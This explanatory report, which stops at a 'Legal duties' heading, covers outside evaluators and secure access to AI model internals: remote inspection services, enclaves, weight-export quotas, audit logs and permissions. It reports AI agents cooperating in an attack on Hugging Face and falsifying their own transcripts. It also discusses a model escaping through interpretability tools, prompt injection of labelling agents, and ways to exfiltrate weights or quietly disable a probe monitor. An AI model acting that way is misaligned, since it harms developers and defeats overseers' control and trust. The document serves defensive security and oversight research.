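In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised them "employee-like access". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff, and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Evaluators with this access might still be unable to read activations, since a company's own employees don't necessarily have that permission.

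Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company says they can receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some details of two of the agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent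 at all* (2026) describe more of the terms.

| Assessor | Task | Announced access | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Six people for four months; OpenAI can withhold information for security or intellectual-property reasons |
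| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints that it can sample from, and records of training, tests and monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Six weeks on site |

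Goodfire has the clearest permission to study internals, but its work is the least like an independent audit, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work for OpenAI. Apollo has stronger rights to inform the public. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It is unclear from the description of Apollo's access whether its team can read activations. An independent evaluator with Goodfire's access and Apollo's publication rights would come much closer to what Casper and colleagues want.

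Critics have focused on access to people. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before talking substantively with employees it hasn't been approved to speak to. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These limits also affect the study of model internals, because employees often know which checkpoint behaved strangely or which probe failed.

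The companies worry that evaluators might leak what they learn. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they discussed having employees watch embedded teams, and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Staff might speak less freely to evaluators with a colleague watching. The ban would reduce the risk of leaks, but if it covered whole organisations, not just individuals, it would also exclude some of the few groups with relevant experience. METR, for example, has investigated incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

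Control over publication was also in dispute. According to Reuters, both companies sought strict control in early October. Anthropic later said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports.

Relations between staff and evaluators have also become tense. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

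Confidentiality agreements and clean rooms can't resolve every dispute, because the public may need to know a trade secret to judge a risk. In METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property. An investigator would need that information to find out why the agents misbehaved.

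## How a model can be inspected without handing over its weights

An outsider can study a model's internals by sending an experiment to a computer that somebody else controls. The owner keeps the weights, and the outsider receives only the results. Researchers already study open models this way through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service that Northeastern University developed with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The US National Science Foundation funds it. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, an open-source Python library.

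NDIF's developers mainly wanted to make large models affordable to study. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Stronger models are expensive to run, since one with 530 billion weights takes up about a terabyte of GPU memory. NDIF's design also matters for security because researchers can study a model without running it on their own hardware, so the weights stay on the server.

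### One experiment, from laptop to server and back

In an example from the paper, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the phrase "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one of its middle MLPs to 10. This change makes the model produce a word like "lie" instead of "truth".

The researcher's laptop downloads an outline of the model's layers and their sizes from Hugging Face, but never holds the weights. For restricted models, the owner decides who may download the outline, so this step also checks whether the researcher has permission.

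When the researcher's code reaches the line that changes the neurons, NNsight records the operation instead of running it. It also records how the operations depend on each other. The result is an intervention graph, a description of the experiment that the laptop can save as a text file and send to NDIF. The server already has the model loaded. It runs the model on the phrase, pauses at the chosen MLP, overwrites the three values and lets the model continue. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each one gets the whole graph but only its own share of the weights. The server then returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

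The graph connects to the model through reads, which the paper calls getters, and writes, which it calls setters. Let $V$ be the values in the model's own computation and $A$ its operations, and let $V'$ and $A'$ be the values and operations that the researcher adds. Then

$$\text{getters}\subseteq V\times A',\qquad \text{setters}\subseteq V'\times A.$$

A getter carries a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations, and a setter carries a result back into the model. The combined graph must not contain a loop. A researcher can read layer 16 and use the result to change layer 20, but can't do the reverse in a single run, because layer 20 depends on layer 16.

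How much data leaves the server depends heavily on what the researcher saves. The example saves the model's full output and then picks the highest-scoring token on the laptop. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the logits for a five-token prompt take up about 1.3 megabytes at two bytes each. Moving one line of code so that the token is picked on the server would reduce this to a few bytes.

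### Why a graph is safer than code

A program that can run arbitrary code can open files, connect to the internet and sometimes read other programs' memory. The intervention graphs in the 2024 paper could contain only operations on arrays of numbers, including the 217 basic ones in PyTorch, the software that runs most such models. A researcher therefore could not write a graph that included an instruction to send the weights file.

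Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic that let researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. Sharing one running model would have been unsafe, so each user needed a separate copy, which was expensive.

The restricted language still lets researchers compute gradients, update weights and run training loops. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, users work with a copy of the model's parameters and can't access the originals directly. This stops one researcher from damaging the model for everyone else, but the copy contains the same numbers as the original. That doesn't matter for Llama, whose weights are public. A service for a closed model would also have to prevent users from saving weights. This is hard to do with a filter, because users who choose the inputs to a weight matrix can read it off one column at a time, and each column looks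 like any other activation vector.

NNsight has also changed since the paper. In January 2026, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) rewrote the part of the library that packages remote experiments. According to an automated review, the library sends functions to the server as source code so that the user and the server can run different versions of Python. Another addition lets users send their own Python modules with a request. By November 2026, users could write "ordinary Python" inside an experiment, according to the package page for nnsight 0.8.4. They still mark values for saving in much the same way.

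Source code can do far more than a list of array operations, so the server needs other protections. NDIF's technical guide has a section on a whitelist of Python modules for remote runs, which suggests that the server accepts only approved ones. A whitelist helps, but an approved module can still contain risky functions. PyTorch, for example, has functions that read and write files. The new packing method is also based on Python's pickle format, and Python's documentation warns that opening a pickle from an untrusted sender can run malicious code. The 2024 argument that users can't express anything dangerous no longer applies automatically, though the server could still be safe if it runs each job in an isolated process without access to files or the network.

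### Sharing one model with strangers

NDIF keeps one running copy of each popular model for many people to share, which saves a lot of money and time. In the paper's tests, a standard experiment ran faster through NDIF than on a dedicated machine for models with about 3 billion weights or more. Researchers also spent almost no time loading the model, because the server had already loaded it. Sharing a copy also means that strangers' experiments run on the same hardware.

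When a service processes prompts from two users in one batch, their activations are rows in the same table, and the software has to show each user only their own rows. NNsight separates rows this way when one researcher batches several prompts, and a shared service needs the same separation between users. An indexing mistake could give one user another's activations, from which they might recover the prompt. One user's change to the model could also remain in place for the next user, who would get wrong results without knowing why. A long training loop could make everyone else wait.

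Users also have to trust the server's operator, who can see their prompts, experiments and results. An auditor may want to hide from the developer what a probe is meant to detect, just as it would hide its test questions. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, proposes hosts with no stake in the model or the research, and sees NDIF, the National Science Foundation's service, as the first. But so far NDIF hosts only open models. Its computing time goes to researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, but anyone with their own hardware can install the software.

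### The European pilot

In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small university could run the same kind of service. They ran NDIF's software on an eight-GPU server at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany and let 16 researchers from seven countries use it for about six weeks in May and June 2025. The largest regularly available model, a 70-billion-weight version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained further, needed five of the GPUs.

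Use of the service rose to more than 700 requests on the busiest day. The server completed most of them, though models sometimes froze or crashed when they were spread over several GPUs. Researchers particularly liked not having to host a model themselves. About half of those who gave feedback estimated that the service saved them 10% to 30% of their time, a third put it at 30% to 50%, and one person at over 50%. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants replied, and these shares are consistent with only six respondents, so the estimates are weak evidence of how much time the service saves.

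Participants complained that some downloads of activations took up to 30 minutes and that the service had no built-in way to train a feature dictionary remotely. They asked to chain several steps together on the server, such as selecting the strongest activations and then applying a probe. They wanted this for convenience, but it would also have meant that fewer raw activations left the server. Doing the work on the server also saved time in the paper's speed tests, where NDIF was much faster than Petals, an older system that sends activations to the user's computer, waits for the user to change them and takes them back.

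The pilot can't show whether such a service would keep weights secret, because all of its models were public. User roles and quotas were still plans when Heithoff and colleagues wrote their report.

### How much leaves the server

Consider a closed model with a trillion weights and a residual stream 10,000 numbers wide. At two bytes per number, the weights take up 2 terabytes and the residual stream for one token at one layer takes up 20 kilobytes. Here is what a researcher would export for a million tokens:

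| Result | Size |
|---|---|
| The residual stream at one layer | 20 gigabytes |
| One probe score per token | 2 megabytes |
| The average residual stream | 20 kilobytes |
| The share of tokens that a probe flagged | 2 bytes |

Bau suggests limiting how much data can leave the service. He argues that because researchers can do nearly all their work on the server, the limit could be low enough that stealing a large model would use up all users' combined allowance for months or years. For the model above to take a year, all users together could export at most 5.5 gigabytes a day. With 1,000 users, each would get 5.5 megabytes a day, enough for 274 residual-stream vectors or 2.7 million probe scores. The limit would severely restrict researchers who want raw activations but hardly affect those who need only scores.

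The server lets users do arithmetic, so a thief who had found a way to read the weights could round them to 4 bits to fit more of them within the export limit. Exporting them all would then take three months, which would still give the operator time to notice.

The daily limit protects small parts of the model much less. As the attack on a layer's inputs and outputs showed, a user can solve for a linear map of width 10,000 with 10,000 varied pairs of vectors. These pairs total 400 megabytes, or 0.02% of the size of the model. One user could export them in 73 days without exceeding the daily limit, and ten cooperating accounts could do it in just over a week. Users who can set the inputs themselves need to export only the outputs, which takes half the time. An operator could lower the limit further, but a refusal direction is a single 20-kilobyte vector, which would fit under almost any limit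 that allows useful research.

The operator therefore has to restrict the kind of values people export as well as the number of bytes. One sensible rule would stop anyone from exporting both the inputs and the outputs of the same linear map, and another would apply the byte limit to a whole research group's exports over months. The rules also have to cover every route by which data can leave. NNsight can run part of an experiment on the user's computer mid-run, and that part may need activations as its input. Printed messages and error reports can also contain numbers from the model.

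### Why scores leak less, and when they don't

A probe score compresses 10,000 numbers into one. For a small example, let the activation vector be $h=(3,5)$ and the probe $w=(1,1)$. The score is

$$w\cdot h=3+5=8,$$

which would be the same for $(1,7)$, $(4,4)$ and infinitely many other vectors. Somebody who sees only the 8 can't tell which one the model computed.

This protection disappears if the user can apply as many probes as they like. A second probe, $(1,-1)$, gives $-2$, and only $(3,5)$ fits both scores. In the larger model, 10,000 independent probes on the same token reveal the whole vector, and their scores take up the same 20 kilobytes as the vector itself. The user could also choose probes that each read a single entry. Scores are safer if the operator limits how many different probes anyone can apply to the same text, or must approve each probe first.

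Summaries over large groups of texts leak even less. An operator should also refuse requests for groups that differ by only a few texts, because comparing their averages can expose a single user's vector. These precautions matter a great deal for privacy when the prompts come from customers, but little when auditors wrote the test prompts themselves and already know the text.

### Secure enclaves

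On an ordinary server, the operator can see everything. A secure enclave reduces that trust by running a program in a protected part of a computer that even the machine's administrator isn't supposed to be able to read. Suppose a developer wants to keep its weights secret and an auditor wants to keep a test secret. They could proceed like this:

1. Both sides agree on a program that loads the model, runs the test and outputs one result. Each calculates the program's fingerprint, $m=H(\text{program})$, a short number that changes if anybody alters the program.
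2. The computer starts the program in the enclave. The processor calculates the fingerprint itself and signs it, using a key that only genuine chips should hold. It also signs a new random number $n$, so that nobody can reuse an old proof, and the enclave's public encryption key $k$. The proof is $\mathrm{Sign}(m,n,k)$.
3. Both sides check the signature and compare the fingerprints. If they match, the developer encrypts the weights with $k$ and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only this enclave can read either.
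4. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to memory.
5. The program releases the agreed result, for instance that a deception probe flagged 3% of the transcripts, and then deletes its inputs.

The proof shows which program is running, but a badly written program gets an equally valid proof. The enclave will run the agreed program even if an error makes it print part of the weights, so both sides need people who can read the code. The proof also doesn't show that the developer supplied the model it sells. To check that, the enclave could publish a fingerprint of the weights, and the developer would have to prove that the servers behind its product use weights with the same fingerprint.

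Large models run mainly on GPUs, so the GPU has to be part of the protected area. Nvidia's data-centre chips have offered this since the H100. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured a slowdown of under 7% for typical language-model requests, mostly from moving data between the main processor and the GPU. A probe that stays on the GPU should therefore lose little speed, but an analysis that constantly copies activations to the main processor would probably lose more.

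OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested this idea with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in a pilot that used GPT-2 in place of a confidential model. The pilot showed that the procedure can work, but GPT-2's smallest version has only 124 million weights. A frontier model needs many GPUs that all have to prove their identity and encrypt their traffic with each other, and the pilot provides little evidence of how much that would cost.

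### Computing on secrets without trusting a chip

With multiparty computation, the two sides rely on mathematics instead of protected hardware. They split every secret number into random-looking parts and give each part to a different computer. For example, a weight of 7 might be split into 12 and $-5$. If the input is 3 and needn't be secret, one computer calculates $12\times3=36$ and the other calculates $-5\times3=-15$. The results add up to 21, which equals $7\times3$, although neither computer ever held the 7.

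The method becomes slow when the input is secret too. Multiplying two hidden numbers requires the computers to exchange messages, and the nonlinear steps in a transformer require many more. *PUMA* (2023), a system for this kind of computation, took about five minutes to generate one token with LLaMA 7B, while an ordinary GPU generates dozens every second. At PUMA's speed, a test with 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take almost two years. Later systems are faster, but frontier models are far larger, so for now the method is more realistic for small parts of a computation. For example, two parties could use it to apply a secret linear probe to activations, because that needs only multiplication and addition.

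### Attacks on the hardware

Enclaves are secure only if attackers can't extract the chip's secrets, and researchers have repeatedly extracted them. In autumn 2025, academics published three attacks that read or manipulate the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Two of them, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on older DDR4 memory, and Battering RAM used a device that cost about $50. The third, TEE.fail, used equipment costing under $1,000 and worked on current Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory. It extracted the keys that sign the proofs, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected computer as an enclave. It could also undermine the proofs for Nvidia's GPUs, although it didn't break the GPUs themselves.

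All three attacks need physical access to the server. Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against this kind of tampering, so users can't expect a software update to fix it. StackWarp, which researchers in Germany disclosed in January 2026, needs no physical access. It lets someone who already controls the host machine interfere with protected programs on AMD processors. AMD has issued patches.

Enclaves remain useful after these results, but their security depends on who has physical access to the server. If the server is in the developer's own data centre, the weights are about as safe as before, but the auditor's secret test is at risk. If it is in the auditor's office, the weights are at risk instead, which is much more serious because the auditor could obtain the whole model. A neutral data centre with cameras and locked racks would protect both sides better. Each side should also ask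 for proof of the machine's location, which a signature from a chip doesn't provide.

### Four ways to give a researcher access

| | Download | On-site visit | Remote service | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research possible | Everything the researcher's hardware can handle | Whatever the developer permits, including close work with its staff | Probes, steering, gradients and short training runs | Tests and probes that both sides have agreed in advance |
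| What could leak | All the weights, permanently | What visitors remember, write down or manage to copy | Saved values, small parts of the model, and more if the isolation fails | The agreed result, and more if the program or the chip has a flaw |
| Main cost | Hardware for each research group | Travel, supervision and the time of the developer's staff | Shared hardware and people to maintain it | Writing and checking the program, and a secure location |
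| Poor fit | Closed models | Long projects and replication by other groups | Work that needs raw activations on the researcher's own computer | Open-ended exploration |

The hardware needed to run a downloaded model is a serious obstacle. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the large open models that NDIF was designed to host, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they need at least eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs. At an assumed $3 an hour per GPU, that costs about $24,000 a month. A shared service spreads this cost over its users. An enclave's 7% slowdown would add only about $1,700 a month, so legal and engineering work would probably cost more than the lost speed.

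Training a feature dictionary is difficult unless the researcher can download the model. The activations take too long to transfer, so the dictionary has to be trained where the model is hosted. A dictionary for the 10,000-wide model, trained on 8 billion tokens like some of those in Gemma Scope, would need 160 terabytes of activations from a single layer. Transferring them would take a month at 60 megabytes per second, the network speed in NDIF's tests, and about 80,000 years under the export limit of 5.5 megabytes a day.

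Even the finished dictionary is large. One with 16,000 features takes up 640 megabytes, or almost four months' allowance, and one with a million features takes up 40 gigabytes. The operator could keep the dictionary on the server and let the researcher use it there. That way, someone who later steals the weights from somewhere else would not get the dictionary too.

An on-site visitor can train a dictionary if the developer provides the computing power, but a visit of a few days leaves little time to find and correct a failed run. Enclaves are even less suitable, because people who train dictionaries repeatedly change the settings after seeing the results, and need to read many passages to work out what a feature means. Each change to the program gives it a new fingerprint that both sides have to approve. They could approve a program that accepts different settings, but somebody would still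 have to decide which passages may leave the enclave. Circuit tracing is also poorly suited to enclaves, because the researcher chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one.

A probe suits an enclave much better. The auditor can develop the method on an open model through a service like NDIF, where exploring is easy and exposes no secrets. The finished probe probably won't work on the closed model, whose internal directions differ, so the auditor can bring the encrypted labelled examples instead. The agreed program can then use them to train a new probe inside the enclave, test it on examples the probe hasn't seen, and release only the error rate and the final score.

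## Permissions, logs and storage rules inside a developer

A developer's own researchers usually have much freer access to its models than outsiders do, although many could do their work without direct access to the weights. Users of Tinker, a service that the company Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, work this way. They write their own training methods for open models, but the server accepts only a few kinds of instruction, such as computing gradients on some examples, updating a small add-on to the model, or generating text. The weights stay on the server, which doesn't run the users' code. If a developer gave its staff a similar service, its weights would be harder to steal. The developer could also record everything its models write, which is impossible when a researcher can load the weights and run them unobserved.

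Interpretability is the main kind of research that doesn't fit such a service well, because researchers need to read and change values inside the model. One compromise is to let staff read the residual stream at approved layers and add vectors to it, which would probably cover most work with probes and steering. Each experiment would have to run on the servers that host the model and read or change only activations from its own prompts, as on NDIF, the shared research service. Circuit tracing needs more operations than these, and an attacker could try to exploit each extra one the server allows.

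### Five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes five security levels, drawing on interviews with more than 30 experts. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The last column of the table applies the levels to interpretability and isn't part of RAND's scheme.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures for weights | Consequence for interpretability |
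|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Encryption, a record of who opened the weights | Dictionaries and activations go into storage with access controls |
| 2 | A professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, a check on every copy | No experiments with the company's models on laptops |
| 3 | Ten professionals with up to $1 million, or an insider | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff | Ordinary interpretability software needs a restricted server or an isolated room |
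| 4 | A state agency with 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Hardware that limits all output, logs that nobody can edit | Researchers train dictionaries beside the model, and only small results leave |
| 5 | A state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, except for production | Researchers work under supervision inside that network |

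RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5. Level 3 would affect interpretability teams most, because anyone who can read the weights can copy them. RAND points out that popular interpretability software gives its users full access to the weights and so doesn't meet level 3.

Researchers can still work at level 3 in several ways. The security team can approve a set of functions that are hard to abuse, but it has to choose them carefully, because even a function that returns one weight at a time lets a user extract the whole model through repeated calls. Alternatively, researchers can run any code on a server that limits how much data comes out, or on an isolated network in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. RAND would let at most 100 people use the output-restricted server, 50 use the isolated network, and 20 copy the weights.

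RAND also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte of output per researcher per month. For a model with a residual stream 10,000 numbers wide, that is enough for 50,000 activation vectors at two bytes per number. A researcher could easily train a probe at home with that many, but not a sparse autoencoder. A thief with one account would need 83 years to export a 1-terabyte model, or 21 years after rounding its weights from 16 bits to 4. But RAND's example allows 50 such accounts, which together could export the rounded model in five months. The same recommendation gives 1% of the model's size per year as an example of a safe total, and 50 full quotas would come to 60% per year. A developer therefore needs a cap on total output as well as personal quotas. Fifty dishonest researchers are unlikely, but someone might steal many passwords, or many copies of one AI agent might work together.

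Some experts thought that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others saw no need to cut access that far. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others thought would hurt research without stopping thieves.

At security level 3, RAND recommends guarding against insiders with background checks for all staff, and extensive screening every six months for those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. It also cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Unusual requests are common in interpretability research, so colleagues who understand the work are more likely than a security team to recognise one that makes no sense.

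### Secrets small enough to remember

Output limits protect weights because the files are enormous, but they don't stop someone from copying out a 14-kilobyte probe or revealing a monitor's layer and threshold in one sentence of conversation.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to know-how that makes AI systems more capable, cheaper or easier to deploy. It excludes weights and raw datasets. Knowing which layer gives a reliable deception probe might count as such know-how if it improves a product, but an archive of activations is closer to raw data. The paper's advice therefore applies better to what an interpretability team knows than to the files it stores.

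The main recommendation is to compartmentalise information so that few people know all of it. In an interpretability team, one person might choose a probe's layer and training data while another sets its threshold, and neither would see the full list of monitors. The experts at the workshop worried most about people, including employees who reveal too much in casual conversations or conference talks. An internal AI assistant that can search the whole codebase is another risk, because it may show restricted material to people who aren't allowed to see it.

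Compartments hinder interpretability in particular because they leave fewer people to check a probe for faults, as clean teams do in audits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be greater for knowledge than for weights. They leave each company to decide which knowledge to protect, and a company could reasonably choose a high level of protection for its weights and a lower one for its know-how.

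### Separate rights for separate jobs

Least privilege means giving people only the access their work requires, and RAND includes it at level 1. A developer could apply it to interpretability by separating four rights: reading activations, changing them, exporting data and seeing feature labels. The following scheme applies the principle to three jobs, though no existing standard prescribes it.

| Right | Researcher studying refusals | Engineer running the live monitor | Annotator describing features |
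|---|---|---|---|
| Read activations | The residual stream at approved layers, for test prompts | Only probe scores, for customers' prompts | No |
| Change activations | On a research server without customers | No | No |
| Export data | Scores and averages, up to a quota | Error rates and numbers of alarms | Finished descriptions |
| See feature labels | Features related to refusal | Names and thresholds of the probes in use | Features on the annotator's own list, with passages from public text |

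Suppose the researcher finds a direction that seems to make the model refuse harmless medical questions. She can subtract it on the research server, measure how the refusals change and export the averages. To find out whether customers have the same problem, she sends her probe to the engineer, who runs it on the live service after a second person approves it. She gets back one percentage and never sees a customer's activations. The annotator can describe what the related features respond to but cannot switch them off.

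Access rights that seem safe separately can be dangerous together. Someone who has the weights and can read customers' activations can recover the prompts. Someone who can set the inputs to a linear map and export its outputs can reconstruct the map. Someone who can change activations can use that right more effectively for sabotage if they can also look up which features matter for safety. The system should therefore check what a person could do with a new right and their existing ones combined before granting it.

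Access rights should also expire. At level 3, nobody has permanent access, and at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. Level 4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that gives access to the weights, so that an attacker with several stolen accounts can't approve a malicious change overnight. Emergency accounts need the same attention, because experts told RAND that people in operations or legal departments may have special access that bypasses several layers of defence.

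### What the audit log should record

As methods for editing a model's knowledge become more precise, harmful edits become harder to notice. Barez and colleagues therefore stress access control and auditability for deployed models. Recording that someone opened a model isn't enough, because a researcher may open the same one every day. A useful entry would show what they did with it:

| Field | Example | What it can reveal |
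|---|---|---|
| Person or agent | An agent that researcher A started | Activity that nobody takes responsibility for |
| Model | Research server, version 3 | Experiments on the model that customers use |
| Layer | Residual stream after layer 40 | Measurements on both sides of one linear map |
| Volume | 2,000 vectors, or 40 megabytes | Bulk export |
| Intervention | Refusal direction subtracted | An attempt to weaken a safeguard |
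| Purpose | Approved study of false refusals | Work unrelated to the project |

A simple daily alarm will miss a patient thief. If a researcher normally exports 20 megabytes a day and the alarm goes off at 50, someone who takes 45 every day never triggers it. Reviewers can instead add up the excess over time, a standard method in quality control. With $x_t$ for the amount exported on day $t$ and $k$ for the daily amount that they tolerate, the running total is

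$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-k).$$

With $k=30$ and an alarm at 100, the honest researcher's total stays at zero, while the thief's grows by 15 a day and sets off the alarm on the seventh day, when the thief has 315 megabytes. This is a tiny part of a frontier model, but it could include enough outputs to reconstruct a linear map of width 10,000 if the thief also chose the inputs. The system should therefore check immediately which values a request combines, and use running totals to catch slower thefts. It should also add up exports across accounts. RAND recommends something similar for ordinary queries, so that monitors can detect an attack spread over many small sessions or fictitious users.

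At level 4, every communication with the protected system must match one of a small number of known uses, and anything else raises an alert. An interpretability team would often trigger alerts because it keeps trying new kinds of experiments. Researchers could reduce the number of alerts by describing each new type of experiment before running it, though this would leave them less room to improvise.

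The log needs protection too, because it shows which layers and features the safety team returns to, and a thief could use it as a guide to the model's safeguards. It shouldn't contain activations or the text of customers' prompts. A reference to the prompt collection is usually enough. The people who review the log shouldn't be able to change it. RAND suggests one-way hardware links at level 4, which let a system send entries to a separate network but not alter them afterwards.

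### How long to keep activations, and how to protect the tools

The simplest way to protect a stored activation is to delete it. Suppose a monitor saves one vector from each of a million conversations a day. If the company deletes the vectors after a week, a thief can get vectors from at most 7 million conversations, compared with 365 million if the company keeps them for a year.

Saving only the probe's score would reduce the daily volume from 20 gigabytes to 2 megabytes and make it much harder to recover a prompt. Researchers could then try a new probe on old traffic only by recomputing the activations, which requires the text and the exact version of the model. Recomputing usually costs more than storing the activations for a few months, but it leaves the company with one sensitive archive to protect instead of two. Keeping raw activations only for conversations that the monitor flagged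 would probably still include the most private ones, such as those about self-harm. Each stored vector should reference its conversation, so that deleting the conversation also deletes the vector, including in backups.

Tools need different levels of secrecy. A dictionary for a public model may need none, while the coefficients and thresholds of live probes and the shortlist of safety features belong in the strictest secrecy class. Decoys can help detect snooping. RAND describes fake copies of weights that raise an alarm when opened, and a fake list of monitors would work the same way. However, many experts doubt that decoys are effective.

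An attacker may want to change a tool instead of stealing it. If someone raises a probe's threshold from 0.8 to 0.999, the monitor keeps running and produces normal-looking scores but blocks almost nothing. The developer can prevent this by signing each approved file and having the server check the signature before loading it. The signature should also cover the model version and the layer, or an attacker could replace a probe with an older one that has a valid signature but no longer works well. RAND's level 3 includes a related check that frequently compares in-use copies of the software that protects the weights with a read-only reference copy.

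A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody approved it, but the file may have been harmful from the start. A probe needs only a list of numbers and some information about them, so there is no reason to store it in a format that can run code, such as Python's pickle. Hugging Face's safetensors format stores arrays of numbers and descriptions of them, without executable code.

### AI agents as users of the tools

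An AI agent that trains probes or labels features should have its own identity and permissions. If it uses a researcher's account, the log can't show which of them did what, and the agent gets all the researcher's permissions. A labelling agent, for instance, needs permission to read passages and submit descriptions, but not to change the model.

OpenAI's agents cooperated in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and a separate export quota for each agent is weak protection against such a group. Fifty agents with a gigabyte each can export as much as one agent with 50 gigabytes, so the limit should cover all agents that run on the same model or work for the same team. OpenAI's agents also falsified parts of their own transcripts, so the server should record each action itself and never rely on an agent's account of it.

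Hugging Face also hosts many of the models, probes and dictionaries that researchers share. An intruder who can write to such a platform could replace a tool that many laboratories download. As with edited models, a signature helps users detect the replacement, provided that the tool's maker publishes the verification key outside the platform.

Barez and colleagues propose five layers of guardrails for automated interpretability:

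- Human experts review a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%, without knowing which ones automated checks have flagged.
- The system repeats its analyses under different settings, and researchers test some of the explanations by changing the model's activations.
- Auditors plant misleading features to see whether they can fool the system.
- The system reports how confident it is, and researchers measure its errors on features they already understand.
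- Regulators distinguish automated hypotheses from confirmed findings, and require versioning and reproducibility where safety depends on the analysis.

These guardrails address wrong explanations more than theft, but some of them would also help against a dishonest agent. Suppose an agent labels 2,000 features and deliberately mislabels 100 of them. A 5% sample would include at least one of these with a probability of about 99%. If it mislabels only ten, the probability is about

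$$1-0.95^{10}\approx40\%.$$

Random review can find widespread faults but is likely to miss a few well-chosen lies. Features that affect a live safeguard need a full human check. The guardrails don't limit what an agent can export, so a developer needs permissions as well as these checks.

### Can reading a model infect the reader?

*Interpretability Tools Are an Attack Channel*, an essay that appeared online by August 2022, argues that a superintelligent model trying to escape might produce activations that turn into malicious code when an interpretability tool reads them. The code could then take over the computer that runs the tool. If the developer used the tool's results to adjust the model during training, the model could also rewrite its own weights. The essay compares this to synthetic DNA that attacks the computer sequencing it, and concludes that complex tools will always have some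 flaw that a sufficiently intelligent system can exploit.

One reader replied that a narrow, well-defined interface can be free of security flaws, because it is far simpler than the model or its training environment. Its makers would have to avoid languages such as C, in which memory errors are common, and some large pieces of software. For example, a program could cut the power when it detects a particular plan, without showing anything to a person who might be tricked. The essay's author agreed that this would be fairly secure, but expected a superintelligence to make sure the program never detected the plan.

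That last objection is about whether the tool works, not whether it can spread an attack. A probe that outputs a number between 0 and 1 gives a model very little room to send harmful code, though its score may still be wrong. The essay's argument is stronger for tools that produce text, where the danger doesn't require a superintelligence. An agent that labels features reads the passages that activate them most strongly, and one of those passages might contain an instruction to export data or ignore a safety feature. Agents sometimes obey instructions in text they were only meant to analyse. The agent's interface can't be as narrow as the probe's, because it has to read ordinary language. But if the agent doesn't have permission to export data or change activations, the worst it can do directly is write a bad label.

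### Legal duties

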